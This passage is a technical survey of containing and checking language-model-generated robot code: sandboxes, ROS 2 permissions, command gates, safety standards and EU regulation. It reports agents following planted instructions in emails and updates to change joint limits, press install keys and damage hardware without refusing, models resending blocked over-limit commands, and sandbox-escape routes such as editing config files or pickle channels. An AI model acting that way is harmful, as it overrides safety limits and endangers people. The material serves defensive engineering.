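Generated code runs as an ordinary process. Unless something restricts it, it can open every file its user account can open, connect to other machines and start other programs. Hiding the scoring code from it, as RESET does, therefore takes more than leaving that code out of the prompt. A sandbox limits what the process can access. On a robot, the sandbox has to protect the host computer, the network, the safety configuration and every robot interface outside the contract.

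The safety configuration is often a plain text file with joint limits and maximum speeds. A program that raises a limit in this file weakens a check without sending the robot any commands, and the new limit remains after the program ends. Robot interfaces also need protection because, as with LLMCap2Skill, generated code can write to any topic it can name.

### What no sandbox contains

Once a permitted command moves the arm, the sandbox cannot control the motion or undo damage such as a broken glass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* that "no sandbox contains a physical action." Coding agents can rely on a sandbox partly because software damage is often reversible. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run each task in a separate cloud environment with its own copy of the files, so an engineer can throw away a bad run.

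Wang and colleagues conclude that a robot's safety checks have to come before the action. In their system, Thea, the model can move the robot only by calling tools, and ordinary code that the model cannot skip inspects each call before it runs. They list force limits and safety around people as unsolved. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends hardware safeguards in addition to software checks, because a software fault can cause a dangerous movement before any other software detects it.

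Stopping a program does not necessarily stop the robot. Suppose generated code sends a speed to the wheel controller, and the sandbox then ends the program at its time limit. If the controller keeps following the last speed it received, the robot keeps driving. To prevent this, the controller needs its own timeout, or another process has to send the stop command.

### HexaShell's two processes

*HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) runs the generated code in a separate process from the one that controls the robot. At each turn, the language model writes a short Python program, which runs in a worker process. The program can use an object called `robot`, which cannot move anything itself. A call such as `robot.goto(...)` sends a request to the host process, which controls the arms and cameras. The worker waits until the host has carried out the motion and returned the result.

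The worker imports the libraries it needs and then restricts itself. Two of its three layers of restriction are features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open a file, use the network or affect another process.

Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process permanently give up access rights. HexaShell's worker keeps read access to the Python installation, the system libraries and HexaShell's package, and it can write only to its workspace. Landlock also blocks all of the worker's connections over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic.

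Seccomp is a kernel feature that filters system calls. The worker's filter stops the worker from starting programs or processes and from signalling or tracing other processes. Seccomp cannot read the file name in a request, so HexaShell needs Landlock for rules about particular folders. Seccomp also blocks the kinds of network socket that Landlock cannot. ROS 2's usual middleware, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), normally communicates over UDP, so a sandbox that blocked only TCP could still let the worker reach the motor topics.

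The third layer, in Python, allows imports only from a short list of modules, such as NumPy. Gao and colleagues say these limits give clear error messages "but are not the boundary". Code can often get around a rule enforced in Python, for example through modules that a permitted library has already loaded, but the kernel's restrictions still apply.

The table applies HexaShell's rules to some illustrative cases:

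| What the generated code attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Call `robot.goto(...)` | The host receives the request and moves the arm |
| Import a module that is not on the list | Python returns an error message to the model |
| Change a joint limit in a file outside the workspace | Landlock denies access |
| Open a TCP connection to the arm's controller | Landlock blocks it |
| Send a UDP message to a ROS 2 topic | Seccomp blocks the socket |
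| Stop the process that monitors the robot | Seccomp blocks the signal |
| Calculate in an endless loop | The program reaches its limit on processor time |

Time spent waiting for the robot does not count towards the processor limit, so a loop that moves the arm back and forth would use very little of it. In HexaShell's simulated tasks, a limit on robot steps ends such a loop. A real robot needs a similar limit in the host process.

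*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) states the guarantees of a similar sandbox as conditions on a process P, including every process it starts:

- writes(P) ⊆ W
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(P) = ∅
- wall(P) ≤ T

W is the workspace, R is the set of read-only files, and T is the maximum running time. The third condition rules out any network access. For a robot, an engineer could add

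calls(P) ⊆ K

where K is the skill library. All five conditions ignore the values in a call, so a program that requests `drill(depth=40)` on a machine with a 15 mm limit satisfies every one of them.

The host process is a good place to check those values, because every robot command passes through it. HexaShell's host already rejects commands to move to an unreachable pose and suggests a reachable one. But the host runs outside the sandbox, so it has to treat each request as untrusted. If it unpacked requests with a method such as Python's `pickle`, which can run code hidden in the data, a program could escape the sandbox through the channel meant for robot commands.

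On real two-armed robots, HexaShell succeeded in 76 of 90 episodes, so the restrictions leave the code enough freedom to be useful. This success rate does not measure how well the sandbox would contain code that tries to escape.

"Sandbox" sometimes means less protection than this. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) uses the term for an isolated namespace where a robot controller is compiled before use. Such a namespace keeps variables separate, but does not by itself prevent code from opening files or using the network.

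### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and other processes, and can limit their memory and processor time. It shares the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware, so a program inside a virtual machine has to break through an additional layer to reach the host.

According to *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), the typical sandbox for code written by language models is a Docker container. In the paper's design, the model can run any command and use the network. The container protects the host's files and processes, but the engineer has to restrict the network separately.

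Most of the delay comes from starting the container or virtual machine. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) notes that a new container for every request adds overhead, but gives no figure. Keeping one container running avoids most of this delay, but each program then inherits any files and processes the previous one left behind.

The network is hard to isolate on a robot. A ROS 2 node in a container has to find the other nodes, and DDS normally does this with multicast messages, which a container's default network usually doesn't forward outside it. Engineers often get around this by giving the container the host's network, but the generated program can then reach every topic that has no protection of its own.

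A bridge is safer, and *ROS2 Connect* (2026) describes one for remote access to robots. The bridge checks the client's credentials, then forwards only the topics, services and actions that an engineer has listed. A container with no other network access could use such a bridge much as HexaShell's worker uses its host process.

### Running a safe subset of Python

STELP controls the execution of the program itself through transpilation, which translates source code into other source code. It parses a Python program into a syntax tree and rejects any construct outside a subset the engineer has chosen. It then runs the program statement by statement through its own functions, which add controls such as a list of permitted calls and a time limit for each call.

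Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless programs and 470 unsafe ones. To create the unsafe programs, they had a language model insert one of 12 kinds of weakness, such as an endless loop or access to a private file, and people checked the results. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1% of the harmless programs. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that searches for known patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

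The test favoured STELP because the team had limited the list of permissions to what these harmless programs needed, and most of the unsafe programs called a function or imported a package that was not on it. A robot program can be unsafe even if it uses only permitted calls, so the perfect score does not show that STELP would block dangerous movements.

On 262 programs, STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds, a mean of 4.93 and a maximum of 520. This hardly matters for a program that calls a skill every few seconds. But STELP adds 0.049 milliseconds to each variable assignment, so the delay from ten assignments would use about half of each cycle in a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 52 cm in 520 milliseconds, so an emergency brake should not depend on code that runs under STELP.

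### ROS 2 permissions for each topic

ROS 2 can restrict a program's communication wherever the program runs. A security enclave is a set of six files with one security policy, and it can cover a single node or a whole robot. Three of the files establish a node's identity, and the other three establish what it may do. The permissions list the topics the node may publish or subscribe to, and a signature protects this list from changes.

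The earlier skill for moving a robot forward needs one topic for speed commands and another for the robot's measured motion. The central part of its permissions could look like this:

```xml
<allow_rule>
  <publish><topics><topic>rt/cmd_vel</topic></topics></publish>
  <subscribe><topics><topic>rt/odom</topic></topics></subscribe>
</allow_rule>
<default>DENY</default>
```

The prefix `rt/` marks a ROS topic in DDS. A complete file also needs entries for discovery and parameters. With these permissions, the program cannot send joint trajectories to the arm, although LLMCap2Skill's search returned two interfaces for them. In the tutorial *Setting access controls*, a node with permission for one topic fails to launch when the user redirects it to another.

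These protections are off by default. Even when an engineer turns them on, a node with a faulty configuration still starts without security unless the engineer also selects the "Enforce" setting, which keeps such a node from starting.

The generated program also needs its own enclave, because if it shared one with the motion planner, it would have the planner's permissions. Each enclave's private key is stored in a file, and a program that could read the planner's key could pose as the planner. Topic permissions therefore depend on file restrictions such as Landlock's.

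In a benchmark of a million messages, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) found that DDS security raised the average delay to 1.55 times its normal value. A virtual private network raised it to 3.06 times, and using both raised it to 4.19 times. The relative increase is probably largest for small messages. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found this in a medical system, where encryption added a fixed overhead to each message. A ROS 2 velocity command contains only six numbers, so its delay is likely to increase by a larger proportion than that of a camera image.

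*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that ROS 2's protection covers messages only after they enter the communication system. The protection does not limit the values in a message or ensure that sensor data is true. If a clamp sensor wrongly reports "closed", ROS 2 can securely deliver that report to a program that then starts the drill.

### Generating the permission lists

All these mechanisms need a list of what to permit. Software could derive much of it from a capability specification. For a drilling skill that checks the clamp first, it might produce these entries:

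| Mechanism | Generated permissions |
|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | Read the required libraries, write to the workspace, and open no sockets |
| Container or virtual machine | No access to device files, and one connection, to the bridge |
| STELP | Call `drill` with one number and `clamp_closed` with no arguments, each with a time limit |
| ROS 2 enclave | Use the drilling action and subscribe to the clamp sensor's topic |

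The last row has a precedent in OSRF's *nodl to policy*, which converts a machine-readable description of a node's interfaces into a ROS 2 access control policy. The tool, by Protyasha, has not been updated since October 2021. Its input names the node's topics, so a generator that starts from a capability specification would also need a table linking each capability to the robot's interfaces. This table could start from LLMCap2Skill's interface documentation.

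*The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), a survey, notes that generated policies can eliminate manual configuration errors. But the generator must not take its list of permitted topics from the program it is meant to restrict. If a drilling program mistakenly publishes to the wheels, a tool that permits every topic in the code will permit the wheel topic too. The key for signing permissions also has to stay outside the sandbox, or the program could sign its own permissions.

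### Coding agents with a robot arm

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, examined what agents do when they control a robot arm and can also use a shell, files and the web. Their 36 tasks cover home appliances, an office, a laboratory, drawing and the robot's configuration. In some tasks, an otherwise harmless request is dangerous because of something in the scene, such as an empty pot on the cooker the user wants switched on. In others, the user asks for something harmful, or a third party has planted instructions in an email, a software update or a driver's output.

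The team ran three models in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in simulation. The table gives the number of unsafe outcomes, calculated from the published percentages:

| Model and reasoning effort | Dangerous scene | Harmful request | Planted instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 27 of 36 (75%) |
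| GPT-6 Astra, high | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17 of 17 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 11 | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 of 17 | 5 of 7 | 9 of 11 | 28 of 35 (80%) |

No agent refused a task or asked for confirmation. In every run without an unsafe outcome, the agent had tried to do the task and failed. GPT-6 Astra at high effort therefore had a higher rate of unsafe outcomes because it was better at carrying out the tasks, not because it was more willing to attempt them. On a real robot arm, the same model produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks, with one trial each. It drew prohibited content in three and exposed a computer's memory module to water in the other two.

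Sun and Zhang tested no defences, so their rates do not show how much a sandbox would help. A sandbox that gave the agent read-only access to the configuration file could plausibly have stopped one of their attacks, in which a planted message led the agent to reduce a joint's limit in that file from 320 to 40 degrees. However, an agent that has to update the robot's settings needs write access, so a person or a separate check would have to approve the new values.

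File permissions would not have protected the memory module, because the agent damaged it with ordinary arm movements. In another task, which combined both kinds of risk, planted text told the agent to use the robot arm to press a key that confirmed the installation of malicious software on a computer. Agent frameworks normally ask the user before they install software, but here the confirmation came from the keyboard, as it would from a person. An engineer would have to put the keyboard out of the arm's reach or add it to the contract as a forbidden area to prevent this.

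## Checking each command while the program runs

A sandbox can force generated code to send every robot command through one host process, which can check each command just before the robot carries it out. Even a program that has passed every earlier check needs this. Program C, for example, drives the robot six metres at up to 1 m/s, which takes at least six seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers more than eight metres, so someone who was in the next room when the solver approved the program can be in the robot's path before it arrives. Sensors can also err and actions can fail. If a gripper closes beside a bottle instead of around it, the robot will cross the room without the bottle when it runs the rest of the approved program.

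### The loop of a command gate

A command gate reads the robot's state, tests the command against the contract, allows or blocks it, returns a reason and logs the decision. After a serious violation, it keeps the robot halted. In Python, the loop might look like this:

```python
halted = False

def gate(command):
    global halted
    state = read_state()
    if halted:
        decision, reason = "block", "halted until an operator resets"
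    else:
        decision, reason = check(command, state)  # allow, block or halt
    if decision == "halt":
        halted = True
        stop_robot()
    log(command, state, decision, reason)
    if decision == "allow":
        send(command)
    return decision, reason
```

The function `check` contains the contract. Under the earlier contract for moving forward, a request for 1.5 m/s would produce "block" and the reason "requested 1.5 m/s, limit 1.0 m/s". The program or the language model could then send a slower command. If the gate instead lowered the speed to 1.0 m/s without reporting it, that would recreate the fault in program B, which stopped two metres short.

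The gate halts the robot when a new command cannot fix the violation. Suppose the gate has allowed only 0.8 m/s, but the robot's sensors report 1.4 m/s. Either the sensors or the motor controller must be faulty, so the gate stops the robot and blocks all commands until a person finds the cause, much like PackML's Aborted state. SafeGate's runtime monitor also halts the robot when a condition fails.

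The gate should fail closed. The contract needs a rule that blocks motion when the latest sensor reading is too old. If `check` crashes, the function ends before `send`, so the new command doesn't reach the robot. But a robot that is already moving keeps moving. The sketch also tests each command only once, when it arrives. A command such as "drive at 0.8 m/s" can remain in effect long after the state that justified it has changed, so something has to repeat the test during the motion.

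### ROSClaw's contract

ROSClaw, from March 2026, puts a gate of this kind between a language model and a ROS 2 robot. The model runs in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, and calls tools instead of writing a whole program. *ROSClaw* describes the boundary between model and robot as a contract with four parts:

C = ⟨A, O, V, L⟩

A is the set of tool schemas. Its eight tools let the model publish and subscribe to topics, call services, send action goals, read and write parameters, list topics and get camera images. O converts the robot's sensor data into a standard format. V is the validator, and L is the log. When the model proposes a tool call u at step t, the validator computes

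(dₜ, rₜ) = V(uₜ; P, M)

where d is "allow" or "block", r is the reason, P is the safety policy and M describes what the robot can do. A blocked call returns the reason to the model so that it can plan again. The log records blocked calls as well as executed ones, which makes it possible to count what a model tried to do.

In the tests on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, the policy limited direct speed commands to

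‖v‖ ≤ 1.0 m/s and |ω| ≤ 1.5 rad/s

where v is the velocity and ω is the turning rate. It also contained a list of permitted interfaces. The model could send speed commands on one topic, send goals to the navigation system and read the sensors. The policy blocked all service calls and parameter changes.

Without this list, the speed limit would be easy to bypass. ROSClaw automatically finds every topic, service and action on the robot and describes them to the model. These might include a second topic that also drives the wheels, or a parameter that sets the maximum speed. The list determines which of these the model may use. An engineer can also switch on a proximity guard, which blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 m.

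### What four models proposed

The ROSClaw team used 40 tasks. Twenty had clear goals, such as moving forward one metre or patrolling between three points. Ten were deliberately vague, such as "do a little dance", and ten pushed the model towards breaking the rules, for example with "maximum speed, no limits". Four models attempted each task ten times on the TurtleBot3. The table shows the results for the last ten tasks, which gave 100 prompts per model:

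| Model | Prompts with at least one blocked call | Blocked calls per prompt | Median speed request, when over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 0.18 | 1.22 times the limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 0.32 | 1.28 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 0.78 | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 1.21 | 1.57 times |

The difference of up to 4.8 times mentioned earlier is the ratio of 43 to 9. Without Llama 4, which was also the weakest model at the ordinary tasks, the ratio is 3.4. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance. All four models are now old, and the prompts were meant to provoke violations, so the rates don't predict how often a current model would exceed a limit in ordinary use.

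One rejection also often seems not to have been enough to stop the model from sending another blocked command. Prompts with at least one blocked call had an average of 2.0 for GPT-5.2 and 2.8 for Llama 4. In 19% of all failed trials, the model kept sending blocked commands without changing them, and ROSClaw had no rule to end such a loop. The team plans to add a retry limit, after which the robot would fall back to another behaviour or stop.

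The validator blocked every proposal that broke the policy, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a proposal counted as a violation only if the validator blocked it. The experiment therefore measures how many proposals the validator blocked, but not how many dangerous commands it missed, including any that the policy permitted.

The gate blocked calls more often on more complex robots. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, the share of prompts with a blocked call rose to 14% for GPT-5.2 and 54% for Llama 4, with five repeats per task. The team attributes the increase to extra interfaces, such as those for the arms and for different gaits, giving a model more ways to leave the permitted set.

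The team also compared ROSClaw with ROSA, a similar open-source agent from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both used GPT-5.2 and had to obey the same limits. By default, ROSClaw includes these limits in the model's prompt and ROSA does not, so the team tested each system both ways:

| System | Limits in the prompt | Tasks with clear goals completed | Safety prompts with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
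| ROSClaw | Yes | 84.0% | 9% |
| ROSClaw | No | 82.5% | 12% |
| ROSA | Yes | 75.5% | 14% |
| ROSA | No | 73.0% | 22% |

In both systems, the model broke the limits less often when the prompt stated them. The team attributes the rest of ROSClaw's lead to its tool descriptions and more helpful error messages. But with 100 safety prompts per row, the difference between 9% and 14% could easily be chance, and the team was testing its own system against someone else's. It is worth putting the limits in the prompt as well as in the gate, since this takes little effort and each avoided violation saves a rejected call and a new plan.

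### What a speed limit lets through

ROSClaw's speed limit applies only to direct speed commands. The model can also send a destination to Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2, which plans a route and drives the wheels. ROSClaw checks that the model may use this interface and logs the goal, but does not check the speeds that Nav2 chooses. If Nav2 is configured for 1.3 m/s, ROSClaw will reject a direct command to drive at that speed but accept a goal that lets Nav2 do so. An engineer could set the same limit in Nav2, or put a second check immediately before the wheel controller, where direct commands and Nav2's commands both arrive.

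The goal could also be unsafe, such as a point at the edge of a staircase. ROSClaw's validator could hold rules about forbidden areas, but the tested version did not. The ROSClaw paper describes its guarantees as enforced invariants, "not formal safety certificates", and ROSClaw leaves collision avoidance and workspace limits to other layers.

Commands within the limits can still move the robot in very different ways. Four models were told to make the robot "shake and bake", an American expression for hurrying up. Claude turned the robot from side to side and then drove it forward at 0.5 m/s, GPT-5.2 moved it gently back and forth, Gemini drove it in a spiral, and Llama 4 sent a single forward command. The spiral needs much more free floor space than the back-and-forth movement, and a speed limit doesn't account for this.

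Timing is a further weakness. A model's turn in ROSClaw took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel up to 2.3 m between decisions. If the proximity guard runs only when the model calls a tool, it can approve a command when an obstacle is 2 m away, and the robot can reach the obstacle before the guard runs again. Even a guard that runs continuously has little time to react. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s, which leaves the guard 0.1 m of the 0.35 m, or a tenth of a second.

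### Budgets, leases and a faster check

*DynaHarness* (2026) addresses this by giving each command an expiry date. Its planning model, Qwen3-VL-4B, names a skill and the objects involved. Ordinary software, which always makes the same decision in the same situation, turns this into a command

γ = (m, θ, B, τ)

where m is the skill, θ contains the physical parameters, B is a budget of control steps and τ is a lease, a permission that runs out. If the software cannot work out the parameters or a precondition fails, it refuses the command and records why. Twice a second, it decides whether to let the command continue, switch to another skill, start a recovery or ask the model for a new plan. A separate check runs 50 times a second and tests the budget, the lease and a speed limit of 2 rad/s.

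The intervals between these decisions determine how far a robot can move unchecked:

| What runs | Interval | Distance travelled at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in ROSClaw | 1.3 to 2.3 s | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| Supervising software in DynaHarness | 0.5 s | 50 cm |
| Safety check in DynaHarness | 20 ms | 2 cm |
| A robot's own motor controller | 1 to 10 ms | 1 to 10 mm |

The lease also provides the timeout that a robot needs when a program crashes or the network fails.

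The step budget can prevent a robot from starting something it cannot finish. One group of simulated tasks allows 300 control steps. Moving an object takes about 230 steps and turning a knob about 210, so after moving an object, the robot has too few steps left to turn a knob, and the skill does not start. Blocking an action can also lead to a better plan. In one episode, the model's plan was to push a plate to the front of a stove. The software stopped the push after ten steps because the gripper was too narrow, switched to picking the plate up, and finished after 246 steps.

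A budget limits how long a stuck robot keeps trying, but does not detect that it is stuck. In one round of tests, 254 of 258 failed episodes used at least 99% of their budget. Across a larger set, a failing robot continued for an average of 173 steps, or almost nine seconds, after it last made progress.

A monitor can miss brief events. In a task to turn off a stove, the condition for success was true for only about half a second. Software that sampled the condition once a second succeeded in 25% of 20 replays. It succeeded in 95% when it checked more often and latched the result, meaning that it remembered any success since the last decision. A gate should also check often and latch violations, or it may miss a hand that enters a forbidden area for half a second.

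Disabling the responses to failure, such as switching skills and asking for a new plan, reduced task success in simulation from 74.0% to 63.9%. On a real arm, the full system succeeded in 31 of 40 trials. DynaHarness's tests measured completed tasks, not collisions or injuries, so they don't show how well the 50 Hz check prevents harm. A limit in radians per second also doesn't directly limit the hand's speed, which depends on how far the arm is stretched out. A shoulder joint turning at 2 rad/s moves the hand at 1.6 m/s when the arm is stretched out to 0.8 m.

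### Safety functions that ignore the program

ROSClaw and DynaHarness are ordinary software. If the computer that runs such a gate freezes while the robot is moving, the gate cannot stop it. Industrial robots therefore have separate safety functions that respond to measured motion or to people nearby, whatever the program intended. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, sets requirements for them in the new edition of its robot safety standard, ISO 10218. Several have a rough counterpart in a command gate:

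| Safety function | What it does | Counterpart in a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Stops the robot when a safeguard, such as a light curtain, detects a hazard | A halt after a serious violation |
| Speed limit monitoring | Compares the measured speed with a limit | A test of the requested speed |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Keeps enough distance from people for the robot to stop in time | A proximity guard |
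| Monitored standstill | Ensures that a powered robot stays still | Blocking commands during a halt |
| Restart interlock | Prevents a restart until someone resets the robot | The `halted` variable |

A gate compares the requested speed with a limit, so it would miss a controller that drives at 1.4 m/s after a request for 0.8 m/s. Speed limit monitoring, a safety function, would catch this because it measures the motion. But a safety function normally has no information about the task, so it cannot detect that a program is about to drill into a loose workpiece or pour water on a computer. A gate can detect these errors if the contract contains the right precondition. A robot that runs generated code therefore needs both gates and safety functions.

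Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes with different safety requirements, adds cybersecurity requirements, and includes most of an earlier document on robots that work beside people. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment, the new edition also has a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not apply to the household robots in many of the earlier experiments.

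ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a whole application can be validated as collaborative, because the danger depends on the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings as well as the arm. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a knife. Generated code can change the application every few minutes, which is too often to repeat the validation each time. A plausible solution is to validate limits that hold for every program the model might write, and use the contract to set tighter limits for each task.

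A second standard, ISO 13849, defines five levels of reliability for safety functions, called performance levels a to e. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour of operation. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 300 years on a single robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the components, the structure of the circuit and the share of faults that the system detects itself. Category 3, one of the structures the standard permits, requires that no single fault disables the safety function. None of the gates described so far comes with this kind of evidence.

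### An example with two small computers

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, tried to build a camera-based safety system that could reach performance level d and Category 3 on cheap hardware. They used a language model only during design, to turn the text of ISO 13849 into conditions that engineers could check. While the robot runs, fixed code makes the decisions, with a neural network that locates people in the camera image. The central condition is

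d(t) ≥ v_max · T_stop + d_offset

where d(t) is the distance between the robot and the nearest person, v_max is their maximum relative speed, T_stop is the time from camera image to stop signal, and d_offset is 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. The robot works at full speed when people are far away, slows down in a warning zone and stops if anyone enters the stop zone.

Two identical computers each process the images and produce their own stop signal. They monitor each other's voltage and exchange regular messages, so one can continue if the other fails. If a calculation takes too long, the code triggers an emergency stop. In 10,000 cycles, the slowest response took 57.7 milliseconds and the average was between 35 and 40 milliseconds.

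The team then caused faults on purpose:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Messages from the other computer stop | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The system waits two seconds before treating a sensor as failed, to avoid false alarms. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than three metres in that time, so safety depends on the other computer still receiving good images. The second computer protects against a broken part, but not against a mistake that both share, such as the neural network failing to recognise a crouching person. Huang and colleagues measured the response time in detail but not how often the network missed someone, which is at least as important.

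The formula can also give too short a distance. Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 m/s towards a person who approaches at 1.6 m/s, and brakes at 2 m/s². Its braking distance is 0.25 m, so the formula requires

2.6 × 0.0577 + 1.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53 m

But braking takes half a second, and the person walks another 0.8 m in that time. The distance they need is

2.6 × 0.0577 + 0.25 + 0.8 ≈ 1.20 m

The formula includes the person's movement before braking starts but not during it. An engineer could correct this by adding the person's speed multiplied by the braking time. The error shows why somebody has to check a safety condition that a language model helped to write, because an important term can be missing even when all the others look sensible.

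Huang and colleagues do not claim certification. The slowest response they measured, over about six minutes of operation, is not a guaranteed upper limit. They tested networks for recognising unusual objects and dangerous behaviour only on a separate workstation. The average scores were 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is far too low for a safety function.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

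ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation is a law, and it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It does not mention code written by language models by name, but several of its requirements affect robots that run such code:

| Requirement | Consequence for generated code |
|---|---|
| Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | A faulty program must not be able to endanger anyone |
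| Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings if this could create a hazard | The program must not be able to raise its own limits |
| Losing a network connection must not lead to a hazard | The robot has to stay safe if it loses contact with a model in the cloud |
| An emergency stop must stay engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine | The program must not resume by itself |

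Further rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. A robot that writes new skills during operation seems to fit this description, while one that runs a frozen program probably does not. The control systems of these machines must not let them act outside a defined task and movement space. A capability contract could describe much of that space in a form that software can check. Software-based safety systems on these machines must also record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer or operator must be able to give the authorities a year of this data.

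The Regulation lists software that ensures a safety function as a safety component, which carries its own legal obligations. A company that sells a command gate as protection for people would therefore face much stricter demands than one that sells it to reduce programming errors on a robot with certified safety functions. If the component relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body must take part in assessing it. A gate with fixed rules would avoid this requirement, which is a practical reason to keep language models out of the final decision.

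In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, confirms in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change does not postpone the January 2027 date, and adds that no harmonised standards for AI exist under the Regulation yet. Manufacturers will therefore have to meet its general safety requirements from January 2027 without a detailed standard for showing that an AI component complies.

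## When the contract itself is wrong or incomplete

A manufacturer can write a contract for the task and movement space that the Machinery Regulation requires, and still get it wrong. A solver, a model checker or a command gate then enforces the faulty rule as strictly as a correct one. These four invented cases need different remedies:

| Fault | Example | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
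| Wrong limit | An engineer enters 150 mm instead of 15 mm as the maximum drilling depth | The checker accepts a hole that goes through the workpiece into the table | Compare the number with the data sheet, or measure it |
| Missing hazard | The contract limits speed and reach but has no rule about liquids | The robot carries an open cup over a running computer, within every limit | Hazard analysis, simulation, accident reports |
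| Condition the sensors cannot establish | "Nobody is within 1 m", on a robot whose only scanner faces forward | The condition counts as true while somebody stands behind the robot | Name the sensor that decides each condition |
| Outdated specification | A technician fits a gripper that is 5 cm longer | The collision check uses the old length and approves a path that hits a shelf | Tie the contract to hardware and software versions |

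A hazard missing from the contract is the hardest error to find because the contract contains nothing about it to compare with reality. SafeGate's hazard templates help only if its language model lists the hazard. The forward-facing scanner cannot confirm that nobody is within 1 m, so the correct value of that condition is "unknown", and a gate that fails closed would never let the robot move. The engineer then has to add a sensor or find a condition that the scanner can test.

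### What a machine can do and what it may do

A permission, unlike a capability, covers what a machine may do in a particular place, at a particular time and near particular people. The drone mentioned earlier can fly up to 100 metres above ground, but it may have to stay on the ground beside an airport.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, give the example of a robot that hands a medical instrument to a clinician. The robot has the right arm and software, but the task requires permission to work within 0.5 metres of a person, and the current policy only lets it drive through corridors. A check of message types would approve the plan, and a safety gate might then stop the robot with the instrument already in its gripper.

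A command c at time t therefore has to pass two tests:

c ∈ C and c ∈ P(t)

C is the set of commands the machine can carry out, and P(t) is the set it is allowed to carry out in the current situation. The manufacturer knows C, which changes when somebody alters the machine. The site operator decides P(t), which can change whenever a person walks in.

Using one number for both what a robot can do and what it is allowed to do causes errors. Suppose a robot can drive at 1.0 m/s but is allowed only 0.3 m/s near people. If the specification contains only the 0.3 m/s limit, a planner will wrongly reject the robot as too slow for a job in an empty building at night. If it contains only the 1.0 m/s limit, the gate will accept full speed beside a person.

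### Generated capability ontologies

Researchers have had language models draft capability specifications. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Large Language Models to Generate Capability Ontologies*, gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus descriptions of seven capabilities, including drilling, transport and mixing liquids. Each prompt also contained the group's ontology and zero, one or three worked examples. The team looked for four types of error:

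| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | A missing prefix declaration | An ontology editor |
| Contradiction | An element belongs to two classes that exclude each other | An OWL reasoner |
| Hallucinated element | A skill that the description doesn't mention | SHACL rules that forbid extra relations |
| Missing element | A capability without an output | SHACL rules, then a person |

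The error score is the number of errors divided by the number of statements in the correct ontology. Without examples, it averaged 0.51 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.49 for Claude 3. It fell to 0.14 and 0.06 with one example, and to 0.12 and 0.03 with three.

Both models are very old, and current ones would probably make fewer errors, but the automatic checks can miss a wrong value no matter which model writes it. For example, the drilling capability had a maximum depth of 80. If a model wrote 800 instead, the syntax would be correct, the reasoner would find no contradiction, and no element would be missing or unnecessary. Only a comparison with the original description would reveal the mistake.

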